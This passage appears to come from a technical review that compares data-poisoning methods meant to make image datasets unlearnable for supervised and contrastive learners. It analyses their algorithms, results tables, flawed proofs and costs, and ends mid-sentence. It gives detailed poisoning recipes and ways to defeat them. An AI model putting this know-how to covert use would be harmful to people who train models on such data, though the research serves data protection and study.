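Each PGD step is a tenth of the budget of 8, so the five steps in a stage can move a pixel value by up to 4. Suppose a value starts unperturbed and raising it would lower both losses. It rises by 4 in the supervised stage and another 4 in the contrastive stage, reaching the edge of the budget within one epoch. If raising it would lower one loss but increase the other, the contrastive stage undoes the supervised stage's change.

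PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't affect the update. Even if a higher red value helped the supervised head a hundred times more than it hurt the contrastive one, the updates from the two stages would still cancel. Alternating between the losses therefore gives them equal weight at every pixel value, whereas if the poisoner added them together, the larger gradient would determine the direction of the update.

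The two losses depend on different cues. Cross-entropy falls when all the cat pictures share a cue that no other class has. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AU}}$ falls when the noise makes each picture recognisable as itself, and its uniformity term penalises pictures that land close together, even if they are all cats. These objectives conflict only partly, because the features of each class can occupy their own region of the sphere and still be spread out within it. A flat boundary can then separate the classes, while individual pictures remain easy to tell apart. With a shared backbone, the attack can search for noise that produces such features.

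### Does the alternation approximate the maximum?

Liu and colleagues argue that Transferable Poisoning approximates the worst case because the model they have just updated tends to have the highest accuracy on the poisoned data. On this view, the supervised and contrastive models are each the strongest learner right after their own training stage, so poisoning the model just trained would mean poisoning the one that attains the current maximum.

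But the min-max formula takes the maximum over accuracies on *clean* data. Suppose one learner classifies 100% of the poisoned images correctly but only 20% of clean images, while another gets 97% and 60%. By the argument above, the poisoner should attack the first learner, even though the second sets the worst case. Accuracy on poisoned data is especially uninformative when a poison works, because most learners then fit the poisoned images almost perfectly. In a variant of their attack that used adversarial poisoning, Liu and colleagues saw the supervised model quickly overfit the poisoned data, and the linear classifier on SimCLR's features stayed close to 100% accuracy on it. They say the final attack behaves similarly.

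The contrastive model's accuracy during the attack is also unclear. Its head outputs vectors, so predicting a class would require fitting a linear classifier to the features, and none of the four stages does this.

Transferable Poisoning also never compares the learners, and gives each loss five steps per epoch whether its learner is currently strong or weak. The min-max method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues for adversarial examples has a real maximum step, which adjusts the weight on each model during the attack. When they attacked four trained digit classifiers at once, the weight on one that was hard to fool first rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 once the attack on it had stopped improving. Transferable Poisoning in effect keeps both weights at 0.5 throughout, which in their terms is the average case.

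Adaptive weights help more when equal weights affect the learners unevenly. They nearly doubled the joint success rate against the four digit classifiers when equal weights had left two of them far more accurate than the others. In another test, where the attacker could change only 30 pixels, equal weights left all four classifiers with accuracies between 1.5% and 11.3%, and adaptive weights raised the joint success rate only from 84.03% to 91.97%.

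A poisoner could add a rough maximum step to Transferable Poisoning. After each epoch, or every ten epochs to save time, the poisoner would fit a linear classifier to the features of the contrastively trained backbone and test both models on clean images. The poisoner would then give more PGD steps to the stronger model. This test is easy because the poisoner has the clean images, but its result could be misleading, since half-trained surrogates may rank differently from models trained from scratch on the finished poison.

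The alternation is therefore better understood as a search for noise that works equally well for both losses. This may be enough to approximate the worst case if the noise also happens to leave the learners with similar accuracies.

### Results by learner

Liu and colleagues trained six learners on four poisoned datasets. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and MiniImageNet has 100. Both contain photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, while the CIFAR images are 32 by 32. The table gives accuracies on clean test images. The second-to-last column shows the worst case for T-AAP, the strongest competing method on every dataset. The last column shows the highest accuracy any of the six learners reached when trained on clean data.

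| Dataset | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam | Worst case | T-AAP, worst case | Clean data, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.34 | 41.72 | 35.43 | 38.61 | 30.98 | 15.58 | 41.72 | 48.61 | 94.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.54 | 14.25 | 14.81 | 16.51 | 15.37 | 15.25 | 16.51 | 21.37 | 75.55 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.45 | 3.60 | 3.43 | 3.78 | 4.57 | 2.83 | 4.57 | 27.95 | 63.07 |
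| MiniImageNet | 4.62 | 6.47 | 6.63 | 7.32 | 9.34 | 6.12 | 9.34 | 33.03 | 75.35 |

The attack beats T-AAP by 5 to 7 points on the CIFAR datasets and by more than 23 points on the datasets with larger images. The size of the second advantage depends on how well the rival attacks were set up. AUE, error-minimising noise made with strong augmentations, had worst-case accuracies of 28.51% on TinyImageNet and 56.78% on MiniImageNet in these tests, while Wang and colleagues, who invented it, measured no more than 11.7% and 20.4%.

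The noise transfers well to contrastive learners that weren't used to make it. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of each of the four unsupervised learners more than any version of contrastive poisoning did, even a version made with the same learner. BYOL reached 38.61% accuracy, compared with 53.79% on contrastive poisoning noise made with BYOL. This is encouraging evidence for the alignment and uniformity loss, since the theorem that motivates the loss doesn't cover BYOL.

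On CIFAR-100, by contrast, contrastive poisoning made with MoCo was more effective against the same four learners. It reduced their accuracy to between 4.69% and 10.97%, whereas Transferable Poisoning reduced it to between 14.81% and 16.51%. A poisoner who knew that the trainer would use unsupervised contrastive learning should therefore prefer the specialised noise on this dataset. But ordinary supervised learning still reached 73.35% accuracy with that noise, so its worst-case accuracy is far higher than Transferable Poisoning's.

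On CIFAR-10, Transferable Poisoning gives up some strength against supervised training in order to work against many learners. A supervised model reached 37.34% accuracy, compared with 6.94% on class-targeted adversarial poisoning and 18.47% on error-minimising noise. This doesn't matter to a data owner who cares only about the worst case. Lowering supervised accuracy to 7% would leave the worst case at 41.72%, the accuracy reached by supervised contrastive learning. But a data owner who expects nearly everyone to use ordinary supervised training would do much better with adversarial poisoning.

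Transferable Poisoning's disadvantage against supervised learning is smaller on CIFAR-100, where a supervised model reached 9.54% accuracy instead of 3.94%, and it disappears on the larger images. Supervised accuracy on TinyImageNet was 3.45% with Transferable Poisoning and 17.55% with adversarial poisoning, and on MiniImageNet it was 4.62% and 20.21%.

Five of the six CIFAR-10 accuracies lie between 31% and 42%. Good solutions to min-max problems are often balanced like this, because if one learner were far more accurate than the rest, the poisoner could usually lower the maximum by giving up some of the effect on the others. Only SimSiam, at 15.58%, is low enough to leave obvious room for this trade. No step in the method is designed to produce the balance, but the balance limits how much adaptive weights could help. Adaptive weights also couldn't respond to the strongest learner, supervised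 contrastive learning, because its loss is not one of the two in the alternation.

It's less clear why the attack does so well on larger images. CIFAR-100 and MiniImageNet are comparable because both have 100 classes, roughly 500 training images per class and a clean accuracy of about 75%. The attack's worst case was 16.51% on CIFAR-100 and 9.34% on MiniImageNet. Image size may help explain the drop, since a 64 by 64 image has 12,288 values to adjust instead of 3,072, which leaves more room for two cues. It can't be the whole explanation unless T-AAP needed different settings for larger images, because T-AAP had the same extra values to adjust and its worst case rose from 21.37% to 33.03%.

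### Poisons made separately get in each other's way

An easier way to poison both kinds of learning would be to make one poison for each and combine them. Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise for supervised learning and alignment-and-uniformity noise for contrastive learning. They also tested two variants of the alternating attack.

| Method | Supervised | Supervised contrastive | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo | SimSiam | Worst case |
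|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two half-budget poisons, added | 16.00 | 92.12 | 63.68 | 91.65 | 83.75 | 63.47 | 92.12 |
| Two full-budget poisons, added and clamped | 16.50 | 90.27 | 47.31 | 89.06 | 41.16 | 43.31 | 90.27 |
| Alternation, one model per loss | 17.73 | 84.11 | 50.48 | 58.16 | 47.36 | 51.19 | 84.11 |
| Two models, adversarial supervised part | 5.97 | 32.00 | 56.52 | 55.87 | 41.17 | 48.28 | 56.52 |
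| Transferable Poisoning | 37.34 | 41.72 | 35.43 | 38.61 | 30.98 | 15.58 | 41.72 |

Half-budget poisons change each value by at most 4, so their sum stays within 8. Clamping lets each poison use the full budget of 8, then cuts off any excess in their sum. If one poison raises a red value by 8 and the other raises it by 5, clamping reduces the total from 13 to 8. If the other lowers it by 8 instead, the two changes cancel. Noise from two unrelated models will often conflict this way, and Liu and colleagues suggest that each poison acts like random noise on the other.

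Both sums held supervised learning to around 16% accuracy, so the supervised cue survived. The contrastive cue was damaged more, since BYOL recovered to about 90%. Liu and colleagues also tracked the linear classifier trained on SimCLR's features. With these sums, and with the two-model alternation, its accuracy on poisoned training images stayed close to its accuracy on clean test images throughout training, as one would expect if the network gave poisoned and clean images similar features.

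The most informative comparison is with the version that alternates between two separate models, because it differs from the full attack only in that the two losses don't share a backbone. Sharing the backbone lowered accuracy by 42 points for supervised contrastive learning, 36 for SimSiam and 20 for BYOL, but raised it by 20 for ordinary supervised learning. Without the supervised contrastive results, the two-model version would have a worst case of 58.16% and look like a moderately successful poison.

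One possible explanation is the shared backbone. Contrastive training makes a network ignore whatever its augmentations destroy, such as faint tints. A separate supervised model never goes through that training, so noise made for it can rely on tints, which fail against supervised contrastive learning because it uses the same strong augmentations as SimCLR. On a shared backbone, the supervised stage starts from features that already ignore tints, so the noise has to use a cue that survives the augmentations. An ordinary supervised model may find such a cue harder to pick up, which would explain why the poison is less effective there. Tests with greyscale conversion give this explanation some support. Converting the images barely helped a supervised model trained on the finished poison (40.61%, up from 37.34%), but it undoes error-minimising noise almost completely.

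Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial poisoning as the supervised part. They conclude that it does not suit the alternation because adversarial noise raises a loss while contrastive noise lowers one, but their results don't show this conflict. Adversarial poisoning needs a surrogate already trained on clean images, so this variant had to use two models, and the fair comparison is with the other two-model version. Compared with that version, the adversarial variant did more harm to every learner except SimCLR, five of the six, and cut the worst case from 84.11% to 56.52%. Transferable Poisoning does better still, but it also has a shared backbone, and they didn't test adversarial noise with one.

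### Weights and step counts

Liu and colleagues give alignment and uniformity equal weight by default. They tried four other weightings on CIFAR-10:

| Alignment : uniformity | 3 : 1 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 | 1 : 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 35.90 | 38.57 | 37.34 | 43.88 | 46.02 |
| Supervised contrastive | 38.29 | 38.71 | 41.72 | 40.24 | 41.78 |
| SimCLR | 33.95 | 35.66 | 35.43 | 34.04 | 36.40 |
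| BYOL | 39.29 | 38.37 | 38.61 | 33.45 | 37.48 |
| MoCo | 33.68 | 34.00 | 30.98 | 30.33 | 29.05 |
| SimSiam | 16.99 | 18.19 | 15.58 | 12.79 | 11.78 |
| Worst case | 39.29 | 38.71 | 41.72 | 43.88 | 46.02 |

More weight on alignment helps against supervised learning, and more weight on uniformity helps against MoCo and SimSiam. A ratio of 2 to 1 gives the lowest worst case, 38.71%.

There is a mathematical reason to expect something near that ratio. For vectors of length one, $\|u-v\|_2^2 = 2-2u^\top v$. With the constants $\alpha$ and $t$ both set to 2, the two losses become

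$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}} = 2-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^\top v\big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}}=\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{4u^\top v}\big]-4 .$$

The uniformity term in Wang and Isola's limit of the contrastive loss contains $e^{u^\top v/\tau}$, which matches the exponent here when $\tau=0.25$. The alignment term is then $-4\,\mathbb{E}[u^\top v]$, twice as large as the one in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}$. So $2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{uniform}}$ is almost the ordinary contrastive loss with $\tau=0.25$, apart from a constant and the position of a logarithm. Equal weights therefore give alignment half the weight it would have in a learner using that loss. In the tests, SimCLR used $\tau=0.5$ and MoCo used $\tau=0.2$, so 0.25 lies between them. Correcting the weighting gains only three points, however, and some of that could be chance.

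A poisoner could solve a small part of the min-max problem directly by trying all five weightings, taking the maximum over six trained learners for each, and releasing the poison with the lowest maximum. Comparing five candidates this way takes a lot of computation, but it optimises the right quantity.

The number of PGD steps matters little as long as both losses get the same number. With three, five, seven and nine steps per stage, the worst-case accuracy was 41.54%, 41.72%, 42.24% and 42.46%. Unequal numbers weakened the poison. When the contrastive loss had fewer steps than the supervised one, BYOL reached 48.11%. With five contrastive steps and three supervised ones, the worst case was 43.60%, and all six learners were more accurate than with five steps each, even the contrastive learners, which the higher share of contrastive steps should have hurt.

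Liu and colleagues attribute this to the linear probe, which is supervised, so weakening the supervised cue also helps a contrastive learner. The sign rule in PGD may also contribute. If the two losses keep pushing a pixel value in opposite directions, five contrastive steps against three supervised ones move it by a net 1.6 per epoch in the direction that improves the contrastive loss. The value can then go from unperturbed to the edge of the budget in five epochs, even if the change barely improves the contrastive loss and greatly worsens the supervised one. If the sign rule does contribute, a maximum step that gave extra PGD steps to the stronger learner could easily backfire, and adjusting the step size might be safer.

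As the number of epochs increases, the poison generally works better against unsupervised contrastive learning and slightly worse against supervised learning.

### Other architectures, other budgets and the cost

The poison transfers well to other networks. Liu and colleagues computed it on a ResNet-18 and ran the six learners on four other architectures. The worst case was 42.60% for ResNet-34, 44.81% for VGG-19, 44.93% for DenseNet-121 and 42.82% for MobileNetV2. (They print 41.82% for MobileNetV2, but BYOL reached 42.82% on it.) SimSiam was less stable, rising from 15.58% on ResNet-18 to 31.97% on ResNet-34 and 40.30% on DenseNet-121, so its weak result in the main table is due in large part to the network. A trainer who could choose any of the 30 combinations of learner and architecture could get 44.93%, about three points more than the headline figure.

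Larger perturbation budgets lower worst-case accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Worst-case accuracy was 61.65% at 4/255, 41.72% at 8/255, and 32.90% at 16/255, where the perturbations are easier to see. The poison's relative weakness against supervised learning seems to come from the shared backbone rather than from having to fit two cues into one budget. If the budget were the cause, doubling it from 8/255 to 16/255 should have lowered supervised accuracy by much more than the observed drop from 37.34% to 32.73%. Two half-budget poisons, totaling only 8/255, reduced supervised accuracy to 16.00%.

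The attack also needs nearly all of the training data to be poisoned. When part of CIFAR-10 was left clean, the tested learners' accuracy rose sharply, as it does with earlier poisons.

Transferable Poisoning took 15.6 hours for CIFAR-10. On the same machine, T-AAP took 1.5 hours, adversarial poisoning 0.6 hours, and contrastive poisoning made with BYOL 39.4 hours. With ten times the computation of T-AAP, Transferable Poisoning achieved an improvement of seven points on CIFAR-10. The improvement was 23 points on TinyImageNet, which has twice as many training images and four times as many pixels in each. If the time grows in proportion, the same 300 epochs would take about five days there. Some of this computation may be unnecessary, because three PGD steps per stage did as well as five. Using three would reduce the number of passes through the data by a third and bring the time for CIFAR-10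 down to about ten hours.

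## Can a supervised model stand in for contrastive learners?

Wang and colleagues make their poisons with two supervised methods, error-minimising noise and adversarial poisoning, and never compute a contrastive loss. They change only the augmentations, replacing the mild crops and flips of supervised training with the strong ones that contrastive learners use. Their attacks take two to three hours on CIFAR-10, and the best of them leads to a lower worst-case accuracy there than any older method they tested.

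### Lowering one loss lowers the other

The idea rests on an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained a supervised ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random resized crops, colour jitter, flips and greyscale. At each checkpoint, they computed the cross-entropy and contrastive losses on the training set. As the cross-entropy fell, the contrastive loss fell too, although they never trained on it.

This makes sense, because the network has to give the same label to a grey close-up of a cat's ear and a colour picture of the whole cat. The easiest way to do that is to give both images similar features, as a contrastive learner is also trained to do.

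Wang and colleagues support the idea with a proposition about a toy case. A network $g$ turns each view into a feature vector of length one with $n$ coordinates, where $n$ is also the number of classes. A linear classifier $h(z)=Wz+b$ turns the features into $n$ scores, and the square matrix $W$ has full rank, so different features get different scores. All classes are equally common. The supervised loss is the mean squared difference between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The contrastive loss uses a single negative, and both losses use the same augmentations. The proposition gives an upper bound on the contrastive loss that falls as the average supervised loss $\mathcal{E}$ falls. The bound holds with probability at least $1-4\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$.

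The proof compares distances between scores with distances between features. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_n$ be the largest and smallest factors by which $W$ can stretch a vector.

1. If the classifier fits well, two views $x$ and $x'$ of one image both get scores close to the same ideal answer. Since $W$ multiplies every distance by at least $\sigma_n$, their features must be close as well:

$$g(x)^\top g(x') > 1-\frac{2n\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

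2. Views of two images from different classes get scores close to different ideal answers, which are $\sqrt2$ apart. Since $W$ multiplies every distance by at most $\sigma_1$, the features of a negative $x^-$ from another class must be some distance away:

$$g(x)^\top g(x^-) < 1-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{2n\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}}\big)^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues omit the square on $\sigma_n$ in the first inequality and combine the two steps incorrectly. The contrastive loss contains the ratio $e^a/e^b$, where $a$ is the similarity to the negative and $b$ is the similarity to the other view of the same image. The last line of the proof replaces this ratio with $a/b$, which is smaller whenever $a<b$ and $0<b\le1$. For a perfect ten-class classifier with $W$ the identity matrix, features of different classes are perpendicular, so $a=0$ and $b=1$. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.31,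 which exceeds the printed bound of 0.07. Correcting both mistakes changes the bound, but it still falls with $\mathcal{E}$.

Wang and colleagues call the bound loose because a supervised loss contains little information about negative pairs. They add that when the supervised model fits very well, the bound at least implies that two views of one image are closer than two views of different images. With ten classes and $\sigma_1=\sigma_n=1$, the two inequalities guarantee this for images of different classes only when $\mathcal{E}$ is below about 0.00016. A network reaches that level by giving the correct class a score of about 0.96 and spreading the rest evenly over the other classes, which is hard to do on heavily augmented images.

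They also note that the proposition requires a square matrix, an assumption real networks violate. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and, on CIFAR-10, ten outputs, so the features of two views can differ in 502 directions without changing the scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proposition.

The proposition is weakest for negatives from the same class, where the proof uses only the fact that two unit vectors have a similarity of at most 1. Supervised training does not reward separating two different cats, but contrastive training does. With ten equally common classes, a tenth of negatives come from the same class, and with a hundred classes only a hundredth do. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the gap between the ordinary contrastive loss and a version that takes negatives only from other classes. Both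 losses are contrastive, so the result does not show that cross-entropy can replace either of them.

### The two algorithms

Let $\pi$ be a random strong augmentation. For the first attack, Augmented Unlearnable Examples (AUE), Wang and colleagues minimise

$$\min_{\delta}\;\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}(\pi(x+\delta),\,y;\,f)\big],$$

which is the objective of error-minimising noise with $\pi$ added. The augmentation comes after the perturbation, as it will when the trainer uses the released images. Each of the 60 epochs has two stages:

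1. Update the surrogate 391 times on batches of 128 perturbed and augmented images, which amounts to one pass through CIFAR-10.
2. Keep the surrogate fixed, draw another 391 batches, and take five PGD steps on the perturbations in each, with a new random augmentation at every step.

The second attack, Augmented Adversarial Poisoning (AAP), applies the same change to adversarial poisoning. The poisoner first trains a surrogate $f^*$ for 40 epochs on clean images with strong augmentation, then fixes it and solves

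$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SL}}(\pi(x+\delta),\,y+1;\,f^*)\big]$$

with 250 PGD steps. The label $y+1$ is the next class on the list, so cats acquire features of deer. This is the targeted version, T-AAP. In the untargeted version, UT-AAP, the poisoner raises the loss for the true class instead.

Each of the 250 steps is a hundredth of the budget, so a pixel value needs 100 steps in the same direction to reach the limit. Every step uses a different random view of the image, so changes that help in most views accumulate, while changes that help in one view and hurt in the next mostly cancel out.

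### How strong should the augmentation be?

A single number $s$ between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the crops, the colour jitter and the greyscale conversion together. At $s=1$ they are as strong as in contrastive training. Wang and colleagues made AUE poisons for CIFAR-10 at four strengths, trained SimCLR on each, and measured the alignment and uniformity gaps between clean and poisoned images:

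| Strength $s$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR accuracy | 83.5 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 52.4 |
| Alignment gap | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity gap | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Even weak augmentation makes a large difference, since 19 of the 31 points come from raising its strength from 0 to 0.2. SimCLR had reached 89.0% on ordinary error-minimising noise, so AUE's longer and more regular optimisation probably accounts for about five more points, even without strong augmentation.

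The gaps remain well below the 0.55 and 0.87 of contrastive poisoning, so the supervised surrogate can only partly replace a contrastive one. Wang and colleagues also found that SimCLR's training loss was much lower with AUE than with the other kind of error-minimising noise, so AUE noise does give SimCLR an easier way to match views.

Raising the augmentation strength $s$ makes supervised learning slightly more accurate on the poisoned data, and on CIFAR-10 very strong augmentation can weaken the poison. Wang and colleagues used 0.6 for AUE and 0.4 for AAP on CIFAR-10, and 1.0 for AUE and 0.8 for AAP on CIFAR-100 and the datasets with larger images. They chose these values by looking at supervised learning and SimCLR, although BYOL was the most accurate learner on all three of their CIFAR-10 poisons. Choosing the $s$ that minimizes the highest accuracy among all five learners would have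 matched the min-max problem better, but it would have required many more training runs.

Greyscale had the largest effect of any single augmentation for AUE, and removing it from the full set made the attack ineffective. With strong crops and jitter but no greyscale, SimCLR reached 87.7%, higher than with no strong augmentation. Crops and greyscale without jitter gave 56.2%, almost as low as all three together.

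The PGD update helps explain why. A pixel's red, green and blue values all contribute positively to its grey value, so when the view is grey, the gradient has the same sign for all three and PGD moves them up or down together. This makes the pixel lighter or darker instead of tinting it, and a pattern of light and dark survives conversion to greyscale. A supervised model trained on greyscale copies of AUE images reached only 18.2% accuracy, about the same as on the colour ones. When Liu and colleagues ran this test on ordinary error-minimising noise, greyscale conversion made the noise almost completely ineffective.

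For T-AAP the crops matter most. SimCLR's accuracy was 52.3% when Wang and colleagues made the poison without strong augmentation, 44.9% with strong crops alone, and 39.1% with all three augmentations. Adding greyscale alone doesn't help, because adversarial noise already survives it. But the noise spreads features of the wrong class over the whole image, and a contrastive crop may keep only a small part of the image and enlarge it. Optimising under crops probably favours noise that still resembles the wrong class at different sizes and positions.

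Only the augmentations change, so a poisoner can add them to other supervised recipes too. Zhu and colleagues, two of whom also developed AUE, later added them to their poison based on mutual information, which then harmed SimCLR more than ordinary error-minimising noise did.

### Worst cases over five learners

The table shows clean test accuracy for the new poisons. The last column gives the highest of the five accuracies, except for AUE on CIFAR-10, where it differs slightly because of repeated runs. ImageNet-100 contains 130,000 photographs in 100 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels.

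| Dataset | Poison | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUE | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | T-AAP | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | UT-AAP | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | AUE | 6.9 | 13.6 | 19.0 | 19.2 | 11.9 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | T-AAP | 7.3 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
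| ImageNet-100 | AUE | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | T-AAP | 14.4 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 24.8 | 16.6 | 24.8 |

Strong augmentation improves adversarial poisoning on CIFAR-10, lowering worst-case accuracy from 53.8% to 43.3% for the targeted version and from 44.0% to 35.5% for the untargeted one. With the untargeted poison, supervised learning's accuracy rises by 20 points, but accuracy falls for all four contrastive learners, which is worthwhile when only the highest accuracy counts.

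Compared with the best older methods, though, the results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. In the same tests, contrastive poisoning made with BYOL had a worst case of 41.8%, and Self-Ensemble Protection, also purely supervised, had 42.8%. Both are slightly better than T-AAP and much better than AUE. Only UT-AAP improves on them, and Wang and colleagues made it only for CIFAR-10 because untargeted adversarial poisoning is unstable.

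On CIFAR-100, the strongest competing method was Transferable Unlearnable Examples (TUE), which extends contrastive poisoning with a term that makes the noise separable by class. Its MoCo version had a worst case of 22.3%, only three points above AUE's.

AUE's advantage over TUE grows with larger images. Its worst-case accuracy was 11.7% on TinyImageNet, compared with 25.0% for TUE, and 20.4% on MiniImageNet, compared with 48.4%. Wang and colleagues report the MiniImageNet improvement as 38.7 points, but their figures give 28.0. Liu and colleagues measured much higher accuracies for AUE on both datasets.

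The 7.5% on ImageNet-100 is the most striking result, since the five learners reached between 61.8% and 77.8% on clean data. But Wang and colleagues tested no rival attacks there, and they ran the contrastive learners for 200 epochs instead of 1,000. On poisoned CIFAR-10, SimCLR's accuracy rose slowly in the middle and later parts of training, so longer training on ImageNet-100 might also recover some accuracy.

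AUE does better than T-AAP on every dataset with a hundred or more classes, but worse on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because same-class negatives are rarer when there are more classes, so AUE's supervised surrogate matches the contrastive task more closely. However, the datasets also differ in image size, and no test varied the number of classes alone.

Wang and colleagues expect the noise to transfer more evenly between contrastive learners because it is made without a contrastive algorithm. The T-AAP results on CIFAR-10 support this, with accuracies between 39.1% and 43.3% across the four learners. Accuracies vary more with AUE, from 34.5% for SimSiam to 58.2% for BYOL. That is still a narrower range than for contrastive poisoning made with SimCLR, where accuracies ranged from 29.2% to 79.5%.

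### Other learners, networks and budgets

Supervised contrastive learning is a natural next test because it combines labels with strong augmentations, as the surrogate does. On CIFAR-10, it reached 31.5% accuracy with AUE and 24.7% with T-AAP. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it reached 89.04% with ordinary error-minimising noise, so the stronger augmentations appear to prevent the trainer from using it to get around the poison.

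FixMatch, the semi-supervised learner, reached 30.0% and 18.7% on the same two poisons. On CIFAR-100 it reached 12.0% with AUE and 25.5% with T-AAP, so including it widens AUE's lead on that dataset from two points to six. These tests did not include UT-AAP, which Liu and colleagues later found much weaker against supervised contrastive learning.

Wang and colleagues also trained four other networks on the CIFAR-10 poisons they had made with a ResNet-18, using supervised learning and SimCLR:

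| Learner | Network | AUE | T-AAP | UT-AAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ResNet-50 | 16.4 | 8.9 | 33.2 |
| Supervised | VGG-19 | 23.2 | 10.7 | 43.5 |
| Supervised | DenseNet-121 | 19.5 | 10.4 | 37.5 |
| Supervised | MobileNetV2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 27.8 |
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 53.4 | 41.5 | 38.4 |
| SimCLR | VGG-19 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 18.0 |
| SimCLR | DenseNet-121 | 50.5 | 35.3 | 31.3 |
| SimCLR | MobileNetV2 | 41.4 | 29.8 | 19.9 |

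All three poisons transfer fairly well, but their ranking by worst case changes. Ordinary supervised learning on a VGG-19 reaches 43.5% accuracy from the UT-AAP data, which is eight points above that poison's worst case on a ResNet-18 and nearly the same as the 43.3% for T-AAP. On CIFAR-10, a trainer can therefore get past the best of these poisons by switching to a different supervised network, without using a contrastive learner.

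Harming contrastive learning also requires almost the whole perturbation budget. With AUE at a budget of 2/255, supervised learning fell to 34.5% accuracy while SimCLR reached 84.8%. The accuracies were 28.5% and 70.1% at 4/255, and 26.8% and 59.4% at 6/255. An owner who uses fainter noise can therefore still harm an ordinary supervised model considerably, but loses most of the protection against SimCLR.

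### Cost

On one Nvidia RTX 3090, AUE took 2.7 hours for CIFAR-10 and AAP took 2.2 hours. TUE made with MoCo took 8.5 hours, the 2023 version of Transferable Poisoning took 16 hours, and contrastive poisoning made with SimCLR took 48 hours. AUE makes about 360 passes through the data to update the surrogate and the noise, a tenth as many as the 2024 version of Transferable Poisoning makes.

AUE and AAP also use less memory, which is a large part of why they are practical for larger images. Contrastive losses compare each image with many others, so methods based on them use batches of at least 512 images, while AUE and AAP use batches of 128. On ImageNet-100, AUE took 12 hours and AAP took 10 on a single, more powerful Nvidia A800.

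Even a small share of clean images weakens the poison, so an owner who keeps adding photographs has to protect each new batch before releasing it. This makes it important that generating the poison takes little computation.

### A linear probe on clean images

All the contrastive accuracies above assume that the trainer has only poisoned images for the linear probe. Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR on each poisoned version of CIFAR-10, froze the network, and fitted the linear classifier once to poisoned images and once to clean ones. Contrastive poisoning and TUE did about as much harm either way, but clean images weakened every poison made with a supervised method: AUE, AAP, ordinary adversarial poisoning and Self-Ensemble Protection.

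The proposed explanation is that contrastive noise stops the network from learning useful features, even for clean images, whereas a network trained with supervised noise still extracts useful features from clean images. Those features differ from the features of poisoned images, so the trainer needs a classifier fitted to clean images to use them.

Useful features may survive because SimCLR's negatives include images of the same class. If the noise revealed only the class of each image, then in a batch of 512 images it would narrow each view's 1,023 possible partners to about 103, all of the same class. The network would have to use the content of the images to find the right one, and would learn ordinary visual features in doing so. Contrastive noise can identify the partner directly, which leaves much less for the network to learn. Real AUE noise differs from image to image, so it probably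 lies somewhere between these two cases.

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports a similar experiment with supervised networks. It trains a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10, keeps its features, and replaces the last layer with one fitted to 5,000 clean images. At the best checkpoint, the network trained on adversarial poisoning reached 69.99% accuracy. The one trained on error-minimising noise reached 39.56%, only slightly above the 35.97% from a network with random weights. On adversarial poisoning, the features kept improving during training even as accuracy with the original last layer fell below chance.

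A trainer with some clean images can therefore get a fairly good model from adversarially poisoned data without contrastive learning. AAP is unlikely to prevent this because it poisons the images in the same way. If AUE behaves like ordinary error-minimising noise, a supervised network will learn little from it, and the trainer would need SimCLR to get useful features.

Wang and colleagues reply that a responsible publisher perturbs all the data before releasing it, so an unauthorised collector has no clean images to use for probing. This is reasonable when the classes are private. To fit a clean classifier for face recognition, the collector would need unprotected, named photographs of the same people. The reply is much weaker for common classes like cats and lorries, because labelled pictures of the same classes from elsewhere might do, and 5,000 images are only a tenth of CIFAR-10.

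An owner who expects this kind of trainer would do better with TUE. With a poisoned probe, its MoCo version had worst cases of 60.1% on CIFAR-10 and 22.3% on CIFAR-100. These are within about three points of AUE's, and TUE takes about three times the computation.

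## Does it help to target a property of the perturbation instead of a learner?

A poisoner can also try to give the noise a property that many learners should respond to, whatever their loss function. The simplest case is synthetic noise that a linear classifier can separate by class, because the poisoner generates it without a surrogate model. But this property alone does little against contrastive learning. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* that such noise reduced the accuracy of supervised learning on CIFAR-10 from 93.79% to 19.23%, while SimCLR still reached 88.93%, about one percentage point less than with clean training data.

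### Separability by class

Ren and colleagues therefore added separability to contrastive poisoning, which required a measure of separability that PGD could lower. For each class $k$, let $c_k$ be the average perturbation and $\sigma_k$ the average distance of the class's perturbations from $c_k$. Let $d_{i,j}$ be the distance between $c_i$ and $c_j$. With $M$ classes, their class-wise separability discriminant is

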